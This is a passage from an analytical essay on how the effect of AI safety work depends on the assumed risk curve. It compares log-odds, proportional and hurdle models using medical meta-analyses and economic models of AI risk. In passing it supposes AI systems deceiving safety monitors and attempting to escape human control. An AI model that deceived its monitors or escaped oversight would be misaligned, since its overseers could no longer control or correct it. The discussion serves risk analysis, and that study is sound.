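Statisticians often choose log-odds without any such mechanism in mind. Rodríguez explains in *Other Choices of Link* that any smooth one-to-one transformation that stretches probabilities over the whole number line could be used instead. Howes concludes that log-odds are popular mostly because they make the mathematics of yes-or-no events simpler. He quotes the statistician Paul Allison, who wrote that this does not make the log-odds version "more likely to be a realistic representation of the real world" than the alternatives.

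Allison nevertheless prefers log-odds in most applications (*In Defense of Logit*, 2017). Like Pampel, he expects an S-shaped curve because probabilities have a floor and a ceiling, "not necessarily logistic, but something like it". He also expects ratios of odds to be more stable across times and populations than differences in probability. This is a good reason to prefer bits to percentage points as a first guess. The factor of 250 between a risk of 50% and one of 99.9% is less well supported, because a curve that is only roughly logistic can have quite different tails.

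Some statisticians offer a more principled defence based on maximum entropy, the principle that people with partial information should choose the probability distribution that adds the fewest assumptions to it. This leads to logistic regression in some settings. But if we know only the average and variance of the luck in the threshold argument, the principle supports the rival assumption that the luck is normally distributed.

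Christiano's practical argument for bits, that optimists and pessimists can share the unit, mostly holds despite these objections. One participant in the discussion was surprised that Christiano found the unit helpful, asked whether it had helped in any real conversation, and said that nobody's estimates of success seemed rigorous enough to justify doing arithmetic with them. Christiano replied with the hypothetical breakthrough described earlier. Another participant offered an analogy that doesn't use logarithms, in which survivors of a plane crash are swimming west towards a shore at an unknown distance. The optimist thinks the shore is just over the horizon and the pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles away, but they can agree on how far they have swum.

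The unit need not be exact for that purpose. Christiano's breakthrough lowers an optimist's risk from 20% to 10%. The same improvement in research lowers a pessimist's risk from 99% to 97.8% with logistic luck and to 97.0% with normal luck, while Christiano guessed 98%. All three figures are close enough for discussing whether the breakthrough was large. The choice between logistic and normal luck matters more for someone who starts at 99.99%, because the chance of survival roughly doubles with logistic luck and grows fivefold with normal luck.

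Christiano also thought, more tentatively, that bits give a better intuition for comparing projects. A commenter on the same piece pointed out that they can mislead when the projects are gambles. Suppose one plan has an equal chance of giving humanity a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, and another gives a certain 0.5%. The first plan is better, because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only 0.32%, so ranking the plans by average bits would favor the second.

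## Where does extra work count most if the curve has another shape?

The threshold argument gives the log-odds model only if luck follows a logistic distribution. Without that assumption, it gives a more general rule for any curve where risk falls as work increases.

### The density rule

Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes an amount of work D, which nobody knows, and that people will do an amount w before the danger arrives. Catastrophe follows if D is greater than w. A little more work, Δ, changes the outcome only if D lies between w and w + Δ. If D is smaller, humanity was safe anyway, and if it is larger, the extra work was not enough. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls by

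f(w) · Δ

where f is the density of the difficulty distribution, meaning the probability a person gives to difficulties near w, per unit of work. Extra work counts most when the work already expected is close to the most likely difficulty.

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt applies this rule to one-off problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can estimate what it would cost. He admits that a sharp threshold is a simplification, since work varies in quality and researchers may be lucky or unlucky, but he doubts that this changes the results much.

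Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI safety needs fewer than 1,000 researcher-years, a 25% chance that it needs 1,000 to 2,000, a 15% chance that it needs 2,000 to 3,000, and a 30% chance that it needs more. The first thousand researcher-years lower the risk from 100% to 70%, the second thousand to 45%, and the third to 30%. The first thousand lower the risk most, even though it falls below 50% during the second thousand.

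If the difficulty distribution is symmetric with a single peak, like the logistic, the most likely difficulty is where p is 50%. Many people's beliefs about hard problems are lopsided, with a long tail of very large difficulties. The peak then usually comes before the halfway point, so extra work counts most while catastrophe is still more likely than not. The distribution can also have a spike. Cotton-Barratt imagines a problem with a slow, repetitive solution that would certainly work after 100,000 units of effort, and perhaps an unknown shortcut. If there is a 60% chance of a shortcut working before then, the risk is still 40% just before the end, and the last few units remove all of it.

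The forum post *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against replacing the whole distribution of difficulty with a best guess. Someone who is unsure of the difficulty by several orders of magnitude should give only a small probability to the narrow band that a little extra work would cover. A best guess just beyond the work already expected would make that extra work seem decisive. The post recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that a person will probably not make the difference, but that the small chance of doing so may still justify the effort.

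### Equal steps and independent safeguards

The simplest rival to the log-odds model is a fixed absolute cut, in which each unit of work lowers p by the same number of percentage points:

p = p₀ − cw

where p₀ is the risk without the work and c is the cut per unit. This follows if the difficulty is equally likely to be any amount up to some maximum. If the maximum is 10,000 researcher-years, every hundred researcher-years lower the risk by one point, whether it starts at 99% or at 2%. The rule is hard to believe over a long stretch, because it implies that the ten-thousandth researcher-year is as likely to solve the problem as the first. For a small grant and a modest range of p, it may be close enough.

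In a second rival, each unit of work removes the same share of the remaining risk, a:

p = p₀ · e^(−aw)

The marginal effect is ap, so it is largest when catastrophe is nearly certain. Independent safeguards work this way. A safeguard that stops 2% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen lowers a risk of 99% by 1.98 percentage points and a risk of 1% by 0.02 points. The layered defence that Howes describes, known as defence in depth, comes from a 2020 paper by Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg. Its three layers are prevention, response and resilience. A funder who accepts this approach can look for the layer where halving the chance of failure costs least.

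Defence in depth depends on the layers failing independently. An AI system that can deceive one monitor can probably deceive a similar one, so the second monitor stops a smaller share of what reaches it. Howes also points out that extinction may have several independent sources, each with its own layers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people misuse AI catastrophically and an 80% chance that AI escapes human control, which leaves a 10% chance of avoiding both. A safeguard that stops half of the misuse catastrophes would raise this to 15%, while one that stops half of all catastrophes would raise it to 55%.

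A search for a solution can also cut risk proportionally. If each year of work has the same chance of solving a problem that is still unsolved, each year removes the same share of the remaining risk. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies a search in which effort on good approaches succeeds at a rate that depends on the problem's unknown difficulty, so a failure may mean either a bad approach or a hard problem. That uncertainty weakens the proportional rule. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 20% chance of success each year, or hard, with a 1% chance. The first year removes 10.5% of the risk. After twenty years without success, the problem is almost certainly hard, and the next year removes only 1.3% of the remaining risk.

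### Hurdles that humanity must all clear

The third rival is the reverse of independent safeguards. Each unit of work raises the chance of survival, rather than lowering the risk, by a fixed proportion:

1 − p = (1 − p₀) · e^(aw)

As with the combination lock, this happens when survival requires clearing several separate hurdles. A 2% relative increase in the chance of clearing one hurdle raises the chance of clearing them all by the same proportion. The marginal effect is a(1 − p), which is tiny when catastrophe is nearly certain and grows until no hurdles remain.

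Suppose a pessimist thinks humanity must clear five hurdles to survive and has a 40% chance of clearing each. The chance of survival is then about 1%. A research breakthrough that raises the chance at one hurdle from 40% to 80% doubles this to 2%, a gain of one percentage point. Now suppose an optimist agrees about that hurdle but gives humanity a 95% chance at each of the other four. The same breakthrough then raises the chance of survival from 33% to 65%, a gain over thirty times as large.

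The formula has to stop applying before survival reaches 100%, which means the density of the difficulty distribution keeps rising until it ends abruptly at the largest possible difficulty. Few people are likely to believe exactly this about research, but a similar belief is reasonable for a project with a known list of essential parts.

### A curve that peaks at 63%

On a fourth curve, extra work counts most at a risk of 63%. It arises when there are many occasions for catastrophe and safety work makes each of them less dangerous by the same proportion. Write H for the total hazard, which adds up the danger from all these occasions. The risk is then

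p = 1 − e^(−H)

Work that removes a small share a of the hazard lowers p by about aHe^(−H). The reduction is largest when H is 1, where p is 63%. When H is much larger, plenty of other occasions for catastrophe remain, and when it is much smaller, there is little danger to remove. Statisticians call this the complementary log-log curve. It is steeper on the pessimistic side than the log-odds curve because its difficulty distribution has a long tail of hard cases.

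In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses this formula to study an AI lab that divides its computing power between developing more capable models, safety research and serving customers. As in Gan's model of competing labs, safety knowledge scales down all later hazard. In one policy, the lab shifts computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, so customers receive 11.5% less over an 18-month takeoff than they otherwise would have. This lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with.

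The cut in risk is more than twice as large from the higher starting risk, although the hazard falls by nearly the same proportion in both cases, a little under half. A log-odds model that matched the fall from 75% to 51% would predict a fall from 25% to 10%, not 14%. The two models differ more for an extreme pessimist who starts at 99%. The same proportional cut in hazard would lower that risk to 91%, but the same shift in log-odds would lower it only to 97%. Gan's results are not evidence for the skewed curve, because the formula is an assumption and Gan sets up the low-risk case so that a year's pause removes the same share of the hazard as in the high-risk case.

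### When even the order of magnitude is unknown

Cotton-Barratt suggests a different starting point for people who know almost nothing about a problem's difficulty. They should spread their belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a difficulty between 100 and 1,000 is as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000. If the smallest plausible difficulty is x and the largest is y, then between those limits

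p = ln(y/w) / ln(y/x)

and the marginal effect is 1/(w · ln(y/x)). Each doubling of the work lowers the risk by the same number of points. If y is a thousand times x, a doubling lowers it by ten points, whether it takes the field from 100 researcher-years to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Per researcher-year, the first of these doublings is a hundred times as productive.

Cotton-Barratt regards this as a rough local approximation to a smoother curve, which would usually have a single peak on the logarithmic scale. His test for serious ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. A bell curve on the logarithmic scale that just passes this test is so skewed on the ordinary scale that it peaks where the risk is still 99.9%. Someone with these beliefs would therefore expect an extra researcher-year to reduce the risk most almost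 at the start, and a doubling of the total work to reduce it most when the risk is 50%.

A pessimist shouldn't necessarily expect more from a grant than an optimist does, because the two usually differ about how hard the problem is, not about how much work people will do. If their estimates of the difficulty are bell curves of the same width on the logarithmic scale, but with different centres, the same extra work has the largest effect for whoever puts the risk at 50%. The effect declines towards the extremes, as it does with normally distributed luck.

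With an even spread over orders of magnitude, the answer depends on *why* someone is pessimistic. Take a person who puts the risk at 50%, and a grant that would lower it by one point. There are at least three ways to reach 99% from there:

- A pessimist who moves the whole range of difficulties upwards, keeping it equally wide on the logarithmic scale, still expects the grant to lower the risk by one point, as long as the expected work is inside the range.
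- One who rules out nearly all the easier half of the range squeezes the same total belief into half the space. The density nearly doubles, and the grant lowers the risk by almost two points.
- One who thinks there is a 98% chance that the problem is impossible, and otherwise agrees with the first person, expects the grant to lower the risk by only 0.02 points.

The last case follows from Cotton-Barratt's reply to a reader who asked how the model would handle learning a magic spell. He said the value of working on a problem that may be impossible is the value the work would have if the problem could certainly be solved, multiplied by the chance that it can be. The reader described an engineer who gives a bridge design a 25% chance of being possible, but would lower this to under 10% after a period of failure. Cotton-Barratt thought such future revisions hardly mattered to a decision today,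 which needs only the present estimate.

A forum comment on the value of an AI safety career applies similar reasoning. The estimate it responded to took a 10% chance that alignment researchers would avert disaster and divided it by the expected number of researchers. The commenter objected that this gives the average effect per researcher, and that 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. He suggested spreading credence over doublings of the total quality-adjusted effort so far, so that each doubling over some range removes a certain percentage of the risk.

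If each doubling of total effort removes 10% of the remaining risk, one more researcher-year after the first thousand removes about 0.015% of it. That is 0.015 percentage points for someone who puts the risk at 99%, and 0.0015 points for someone who puts it at 10%. After ten thousand researcher-years, both figures are ten times smaller. Under this suggestion, returns diminish as effort grows, but each addition cuts the risk proportionally, so extra work counts more for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely. The commenter noted this himself, explaining that if catastrophe is likely with no effort, there is a larger total probability of making a difference to divide among the levels of effort.

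Both approaches assume ignorance, but people sometimes know more than that. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it, but everyone could see that going from $1 million to $2 million would not vaccinate billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion might. Another participant in the discussion about careers similarly objected that one brilliant researcher may have almost no chance of making AI safe alone, while an organisation of a hundred such people might well succeed. A rule that gives every doubling the same effect can't represent this.

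### One grant under five rules

The table shows how much a grant would lower the risk from various starting risks, if the same grant would lower it by one percentage point from 50%. The figures are based on the slope of each curve at the starting risk, which is accurate enough for a small grant.

| Rule | Marginal effect proportional to | From 1% | From 10% | From 50% | From 90% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
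| Fixed absolute cut | a constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Proportional cut in risk | p | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| Proportional gain in survival | 1 − p | 1.00 (the whole risk) | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Log-odds | p(1 − p) | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Complementary log-log | −(1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.13 |

The choice of rule matters little when the risk is near 50%. Even at 70%, the grant lowers the risk by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the rule. At 99%, the largest reduction is about a hundred times the smallest, so a pessimistic funder who knows only p and the grant's effect at 50% can't tell whether the grant is worthwhile.

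For a pessimist at 99%, the log-odds model gives a low figure, though not the lowest. It is twice the figure for hurdles, a third of the figure for the skewed curve, and a fiftieth of the figure for independent safeguards. For an optimist at 1%, the log-odds figure is again about twice the lowest, which now comes from the independent safeguards.

People's risk estimates and the curves they assume often depend on the same beliefs. Someone who puts the risk at 99% often thinks many things have to go right, as in the hurdle story, where one more success achieves little. Someone who puts it at 1% often expects several safeguards to catch whatever goes wrong, so another safeguard would reduce the risk only slightly. For a pessimist to expect the 1.98-point reduction, a project would have to stop 2% of catastrophes *despite* all the reasons for pessimism. An agreement to delay the most dangerous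 systems might do this, if it held, but a solution to one of many unsolved research problems would not.

### What published models assume

The best-known economic estimate of how much to spend on AI safety assumes a proportional cut with a limit. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, writes the risk after spending x per person as

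δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, N is the number of people, and α is the effectiveness of spending. In the main case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The danger occurs once, after ten years. Jones values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

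With these values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure is large mostly because avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average income. Halving the starting risk lowers the recommended spending to 8.3% of GDP, and doubling the risk raises it to 23.2%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the recommended spending is 5.9%.

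Jones also ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. When the starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, though in a third of the simulations it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or the spending achieved too little. When the starting risk ranged up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and spending nothing was best in only 13% of the simulations.

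In this model, a given amount of spending always reduces risk by more when the starting risk is higher. A programme that lowers a 1% risk to 0.67% would lower a 90% risk to 60%. A log-odds model that agreed with Jones at 1% would lower the 90% risk only to 86%. Jones does not apply the formula to risks above 10%, but solving his equation with the other values unchanged gives spending of about 55% of GDP at a starting risk of 50%, and about 60% at 99%. The choice of curve therefore matters at high risks, and Jones assumes his curve without deriving it from any account of how safety work succeeds. The choice hardly matters for the risks of a few per cent that he mostly considers, because a proportional cut and a shift in log-odds are almost the same at that level.

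Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe the sources of danger in more detail but have no curve that connects spending to risk. They divide the route to catastrophe into four steps: AI that can do all valuable work arrives (with probability p₁), it takes over important decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), or its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (p₄). The risk is

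p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

which is the same as p₁p₂[1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]. Written this way, the formula combines two of the rival rules. The arrival of the AI and its takeover are layers, because preventing either prevents catastrophe. Good goals and the ability to correct them are hurdles, because once AI has taken over, humanity needs both.

Suppose arrival and takeover are certain and p₃ and p₄ are both 90%. The overall risk is then 99%. Halving the chance that the AI has bad goals from the start lowers the risk only to 94.5%, because the AI will probably go wrong later anyway. Halving the chance of a takeover lowers it to 49.5%. A pessimist who accepts this formula should therefore expect progress on preventing a takeover to reduce the risk much more than equal progress on the AI's initial goals.

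Growiec and Prettner use the formula to work out how much people would give up to be safe. They find that people who are fairly tolerant of risk would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, assuming 30% annual growth after the takeover and a 3% discount rate. People with a more realistic aversion to risk would accept such AI only if that chance were below about one in 100,000. In the model, a ten-point fall in the risk of immediate extinction adds the same expected welfare from any starting level. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on safety research. That conclusion also requires research to lower the risk at a reasonable price, which willingness to pay doesn't measure. They think halting AI development is close to impossible, so for an extreme pessimist, the steps where success would help most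 may also be the hardest to influence.

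## Do log-odds effects stay steady in fields where they can be measured?

Nobody can test the log-odds model on AI catastrophes, because a test would need many of them, with different starting risks. Medical researchers have far more data and have studied a similar question for decades. A trial measures how much a drug helps its participants. A doctor then has to predict how much it will help someone whose baseline risk (the risk without the drug) is much higher or lower. That prediction depends on what the doctor expects to stay the same across patients.

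Three common measures of a treatment's effect might stay steady across patients. The risk difference is the number of percentage points by which the treatment changes the risk. The relative risk is the risk with treatment divided by the baseline risk, and the odds ratio is the same ratio for odds. If the odds ratio is steady, the treatment lowers every patient's log-odds by the same number of bits, as in the log-odds model. If the relative risk is steady, the treatment cuts every patient's risk by the same proportion, and if the risk difference is steady, it cuts every patient's risk by the same number of percentage points.

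*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the choice of measure with blood pressure drugs, which doctors prescribe to prevent strokes. The table compares two groups of patients over five years.

| | Lower-risk patients | Higher-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke without the drugs | 1.5% | 20% |
| Risk of stroke with the drugs | 0.9% | 12% |
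| Risk difference | 0.6 points | 8 points |
| Relative risk | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Odds ratio | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Bits removed | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The risk difference is thirteen times as large in the higher-risk group, while the relative risk is the same in both groups and the odds ratio is nearly the same. A doctor who expected the same 0.6-point reduction in both groups would badly underestimate the drugs' benefit in the higher-risk group. Assuming a constant relative risk instead of a constant odds ratio, or the reverse, would make little difference here.

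### Hundreds of meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines several trials of one treatment. The trials usually differ in baseline risk, so researchers can check which measure of the treatment's effect changes least from trial to trial. Schmid and colleagues (1998) did this for 115 meta-analyses in *An empirical study of the effect of the control rate as a predictor*. The effect varied significantly with baseline risk in 31% of them when measured by the risk difference, 13% by the relative risk, and 14% by the odds ratio. Their test would find significant variation by chance about 5% of the time, so even the two ratios vary more often than chance would explain. Significant variation was also more common in meta-analyses with at least ten trials, which suggests that some of the smaller ones had too little data to detect it.

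Three comparisons found that odds ratios tend to vary less between trials than risk differences. *Heterogeneity and statistical significance in meta-analysis* (Engels, Schmid and colleagues, 2000) examined 125 meta-analyses and found that results commonly differed between trials on both scales, but usually more for risk differences. *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (Deeks, 2002) used 551 systematic reviews and found that relative risks and odds ratios were, on average, equally consistent, and both were more consistent than risk differences. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in 64,929 meta-analyses. The paper offers this only as supporting evidence, because the statistics it used to measure variation between trials can be very imprecise and have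 other known flaws.

The tie between the relative risk and the odds ratio is less informative than the sample sizes suggest. A treatment that prevents 30% of bad outcomes has a relative risk of 0.70 at any baseline risk. Its odds ratio is 0.70 when the baseline risk is 1% and 0.68 when it is 10%, a difference too small for trials to detect easily. To tell the two measures apart, researchers need trials in which the bad outcome is common.

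Deeks examined another 114 meta-analyses and found that treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome gave the largest absolute benefit in the trials with the highest baseline risk. Deeks interprets this pattern as consistent with a steady relative risk. The pattern is evidence against the hurdle rule, which predicts that low-risk patients benefit most. It is weaker evidence against the log-odds model, which also predicts that the benefit grows with baseline risk until that risk reaches about 50%.

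### The dispute over the odds ratio

Most clinical guidance favours the relative risk. Huitfeldt (2022) points out in *Mindel C. Sheps* that Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, advises doctors in its handbook to combine the relative risk with the patient's own baseline risk. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) argue in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research* that researchers should report odds ratios instead of relative risks.

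In their main argument, Doi and colleagues treat an exposure, such as smoking or taking a drug, like the result of a diagnostic test. In their invented example, 77% of people with lung cancer and 58% of people without it smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. Those two percentages fix the odds ratio at 2.4, however common lung cancer is. The relative risk is 2.2 if a tenth of the population has lung cancer, but 1.1 if nine-tenths do. They conclude that the relative risk mixes up the strength of an effect with how common the outcome is.

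The arithmetic is right, but holding the two percentages fixed means assuming that the odds ratio is steady. That is reasonable for a diagnostic test, because the test doesn't cause the disease. But smoking causes cancer, so the share of smokers among cancer patients depends on how smoking causes cancer and on what other causes there are. If another cause became more common, that share would probably fall.

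Doi and colleagues also analysed 140,620 trials and found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was. But the trials covered many different treatments, so this result could hold even if each treatment's odds ratio changed between groups of patients, as long as the changes went in different directions. The team also found that relative risks varied much less than odds ratios within meta-analyses, which they attributed to the relative risk having little room to vary when the outcome is common. If they are right, part of the steadiness researchers observe comes from the scale and not the treatment.

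*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats a simpler argument. Because probabilities can't exceed 100%, a treatment that doubles a 10% risk can't double a 60% risk, so its relative risk can't be the same for everyone. But this limit applies only to treatments that raise the risk. A treatment can halve the risk from any baseline, and safety work is meant to lower risk.

The dispute remains open. In a 2022 reply, Xiao, Chen and colleagues asked whether the odds ratio is "portable", meaning steady across baseline risks, and proposed a model that estimates the risks with and without treatment jointly. Doi and colleagues defended their position in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk*, though they would convert odds ratios back into risks to make the results easier to interpret. Colnet and colleagues prefer the risk difference, mainly because researchers can apply it to a new group of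 patients while knowing less about them.

### A drug that prevents a fixed share of deaths

Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* that the right measure depends on how the treatment works. They build on a 1958 paper by Mindel Sheps, who recommended the relative risk for treatments that prevent harm and the survival ratio for anything that causes it. The survival ratio compares people's chances of escaping the bad outcome with and without the treatment.

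In a numerical example of their model for a beneficial drug, 30% of patients with a bacterial infection have a strain that the drug always cures, and the drug does nothing for the rest. If that strain is equally common among mild and severe cases, the drug prevents 30% of deaths in every group. The last column shows what a doctor would predict from the drug's measured effect in patients with a 10% risk, assuming a constant odds ratio.

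| Risk of death without the drug | Risk with the drug | Bits removed | Risk predicted from a steady odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.52 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.56 | 7% |
| 50% | 35% | 0.89 | 40% |
| 90% | 63% | 2.4 | 86% |
| 99% | 69% | 5.5 | 98.5% |

The doctor's predictions are accurate for low-risk patients and badly wrong for the sickest. Among patients with a 99% risk, the drug saves about thirty in every hundred, but the doctor expects it to save fewer than one. The log-odds model fails here because the drug cures a susceptible infection no matter how severe it is. In the threshold argument for the log-odds model, by contrast, a little extra work helps only if research would otherwise have fallen just short.

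For harmful treatments, Colnet and colleagues use the example of Russian roulette, which kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have lived. It raises a 10% risk of death to 25%, but a 90% risk only to 91.7%. The chance of survival falls by a sixth in both cases.

The choice of effect measure can greatly change a patient's predicted risk. An Israeli study reported that Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. Applying that figure to a patient with a 1% baseline risk gives a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, and a steady odds ratio gives almost the same answer. Huitfeldt and colleagues think it more realistic that about 27 people in a million have some trait that makes them react to the vaccine. In that case, the patient's risk rises only to 1.0027%.

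Huitfeldt and colleagues also prove that if two groups have different baseline risks, having the same share of susceptible patients cannot guarantee the same odds ratio unless the treatment does nothing. Their proof relies on the fact that odds ratios do not average across groups. They caution against drawing very general conclusions from this result, which rules out only one possible explanation for a steady odds ratio.

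Their own argument makes two strong assumptions, that the traits that make a treatment work are unrelated to the baseline risk and that the treatment doesn't help some people while harming others. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* warns that even a little harm can make the relative risk vary. If the drug in the table also killed one in 200 of the patients who would otherwise survive, it would lower a 20% risk to 14.4% but raise a 1% risk to 1.2%.

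The case for the relative risk also fails when the outcome is death from any cause, as Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge, because no drug prevents every kind of death. Suppose two groups of patients each have a 10% risk of dying from the infection, but the risk of dying from something else is 5% in one group and 80% in the other. The drug lowers the total risk from 14.5% to 11.7% in the healthier group, a cut of about a fifth, but only from 82% to 81.4% in the frailer group. As under the hurdle rule, the chance of survival rises by the same proportion in both groups, 3.3%.

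### Voters near even odds

Political scientists face the same problem when they study who votes. Logistic regression and its close relative based on the normal distribution both imply that people with a 50% chance of voting are the easiest to influence. Jonathan Nagler objected in 1994 that researchers were assuming this when they chose the curve, as the course notes *Alternatives to Logistic Regression* explain. He proposed a more flexible curve called scobit, short for skewed logit:

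P = 1 − 1/(1 + e^x)^α

Here P is the probability of voting, x is the sum of the influences on a person, and α controls the skew. When α is 1, the formula is ordinary logistic regression, and people with a 50% chance of voting are the most responsive. When α is 0.5, people with a 42% chance are the most responsive. The most responsive point rises towards 63% as α grows and falls towards zero as α shrinks. Researchers can therefore estimate that point from the data instead of assuming it. Nagler applied the method to voter turnout and found that people with a less than 50% chance of voting were the most responsive.

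Few researchers have followed Nagler. Stata's *scobit* command fits the curve, but the instructor who wrote the course notes had never seen anyone except him use the method and had little luck getting it to work.

### From patients to AI

The medical evidence is a reason to doubt that safety work lowers p by the same number of percentage points whatever the starting risk. It helps little in choosing between the log-odds model and a proportional cut, because trials can't easily distinguish the two at low risks, while AI optimists and pessimists disagree over a range that includes very high risks. In the drug example, the two rules give about the same result at 1% but differ by almost thirty percentage points at 99%.

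Baseline risk also means something different in medicine, where about nine in ten patients in a 90%-risk group die without treatment. When one person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% and another at 90%, they disagree about what the same world is like. To judge how much a project would help if the pessimist is right, a funder has to look at the reasons for the pessimism.

Huitfeldt and colleagues also have an evolutionary reason for trusting simple mechanisms in medicine. Our ancestors never took penicillin, so a gene that causes an allergy to it could persist without doing harm. A gene that prevented all allergies in people who didn't take penicillin would have spread to everyone long ago, so it could not explain why patients differ today. This reasoning makes some kinds of drug response more plausible than others, but it has no counterpart for AI safety measures.

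The need to ask how a particular project would prevent a catastrophe does carry over. Consider a monitoring system that is supposed to stop 30% of attempts by AI systems to escape human control. Someone who is pessimistic because many companies will build dangerous systems might still expect it to stop 30% of the attempts. Someone who is pessimistic because AI systems will be very good at deception should expect less, just as a doctor would expect less from an antibiotic if the sickest patients usually had resistant strains. Someone who mainly fears that people will misuse AI might accept the 30% figure but still expect little change in p, because the monitoring system, like the drug given to frail patients, would not reduce the main danger.

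## How does uncertainty about the difficulty of AI safety change the answer?

A risk estimate of 90% can summarise very different beliefs. One person may think that humanity is in serious trouble but could get lucky, however hard AI safety turns out to be. Another may think that safety is either easy or impossible, and probably impossible. Extra work has a fair chance of helping if the first person is right, but almost no chance if the second is. The log-odds model estimates the same benefit from extra work in both cases if its only input is the 90% figure.

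### A risk estimate is an average

A world is a situation a person thinks they may be in, with its own chance of catastrophe, p. The headline estimate, p̄, is the average of those chances, weighted by how likely the person thinks each world is. Suppose the log-odds model holds in every world and work is equally tractable in all of them. A unit of work then lowers the risk in each world by βp(1 − p), and lowers the headline estimate by β times the weighted average of p(1 − p).

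That average is usually smaller than p̄(1 − p̄). The average of p(1 − p) is p̄ minus the average of p², and the average of p² is p̄² plus the variance of p across worlds. So

marginal effect = β · [p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)]

Variance can't be negative, so the headline risk sets only an upper limit on what extra work can achieve. Extra work reaches that limit if every world has the same risk.

| Beliefs | Headline | Variance of p | Average of p(1 − p) | Headline after one bit of work in every world |
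|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every world at 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 81.8% |
| 80% doomed worlds, 20% at even odds | 90% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 86.7% |
| 90% doomed worlds, 10% safe | 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 90% |
| Every world at 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 33.3% |
| 45% doomed worlds, 45% safe, 10% at even odds | 50% | 0.225 | 0.025 | 48.3% |

The people in the first three rows would all answer "90%" in a survey, but the first expects nearly twice as much benefit from extra work as the second, and the third expects none. The person in the last row would say 50%, which is where extra work helps most in the simple model, but expects only half as much benefit as the pessimist in the second row. We therefore can't tell from headline estimates alone who should value extra work more.

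If catastrophe counts as 1 and survival as 0, the total variance of the outcome is p̄(1 − p̄). Part of it comes from uncertainty about which world this is, and the rest from chance within that world. In this model, safety work affects only the part due to chance. For the person who thinks safety is either hopeless or guaranteed, all the uncertainty is about which world this is, and safety work can't change that.

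For a given headline risk, a wider spread of worlds makes extra work less useful, but for someone with a very pessimistic best guess, doubt makes it more useful. Suppose a pessimist's favourite theory implies a risk of 99.9%. If the pessimist is certain of the theory, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.001. If they instead give the theory a 90% chance and give the other 10% to a world where the risk is 50%, the headline risk falls only to 95%, but the average of p(1 − p) rises to 0.026, nearly all of it from the world they think unlikely.

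Tractability may also differ between worlds. The marginal effect is then the average of βp(1 − p), using each world's β. In the second row of the table, doubling β in the worlds at even odds would double the result to 0.10, slightly more than the result for the person who puts every world at 90%.

### One bit in every world

The second row also shows that halving the odds in every world doesn't necessarily halve the overall odds. The doomed worlds account for 80 of the 90 percentage points of risk, and they stay doomed. In the remaining worlds the risk falls from 50% to 33%, so they contribute 6.7 points instead of 10. The overall odds fall from 9 to 1 to 6.5 to 1, a drop of about half a bit. Huitfeldt and colleagues' proof about drugs relied on the same property of odds.

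The log-odds model can't hold both at each possible level of difficulty and for the overall risk, unless the risk is the same at every level. Anyone who uses the model therefore has to decide which of the two it describes. The threshold argument, in which research must reach an unknown level of quality, shows how much this choice can matter. If luck has a standard deviation of one unit, and uncertainty about the threshold adds an independent standard deviation of two units, the combined standard deviation is about 2.2. With normal distributions, someone who puts the risk at 50% should then expect extra safety effort to have less than half the effect it would have if luck were the only source of uncertainty.

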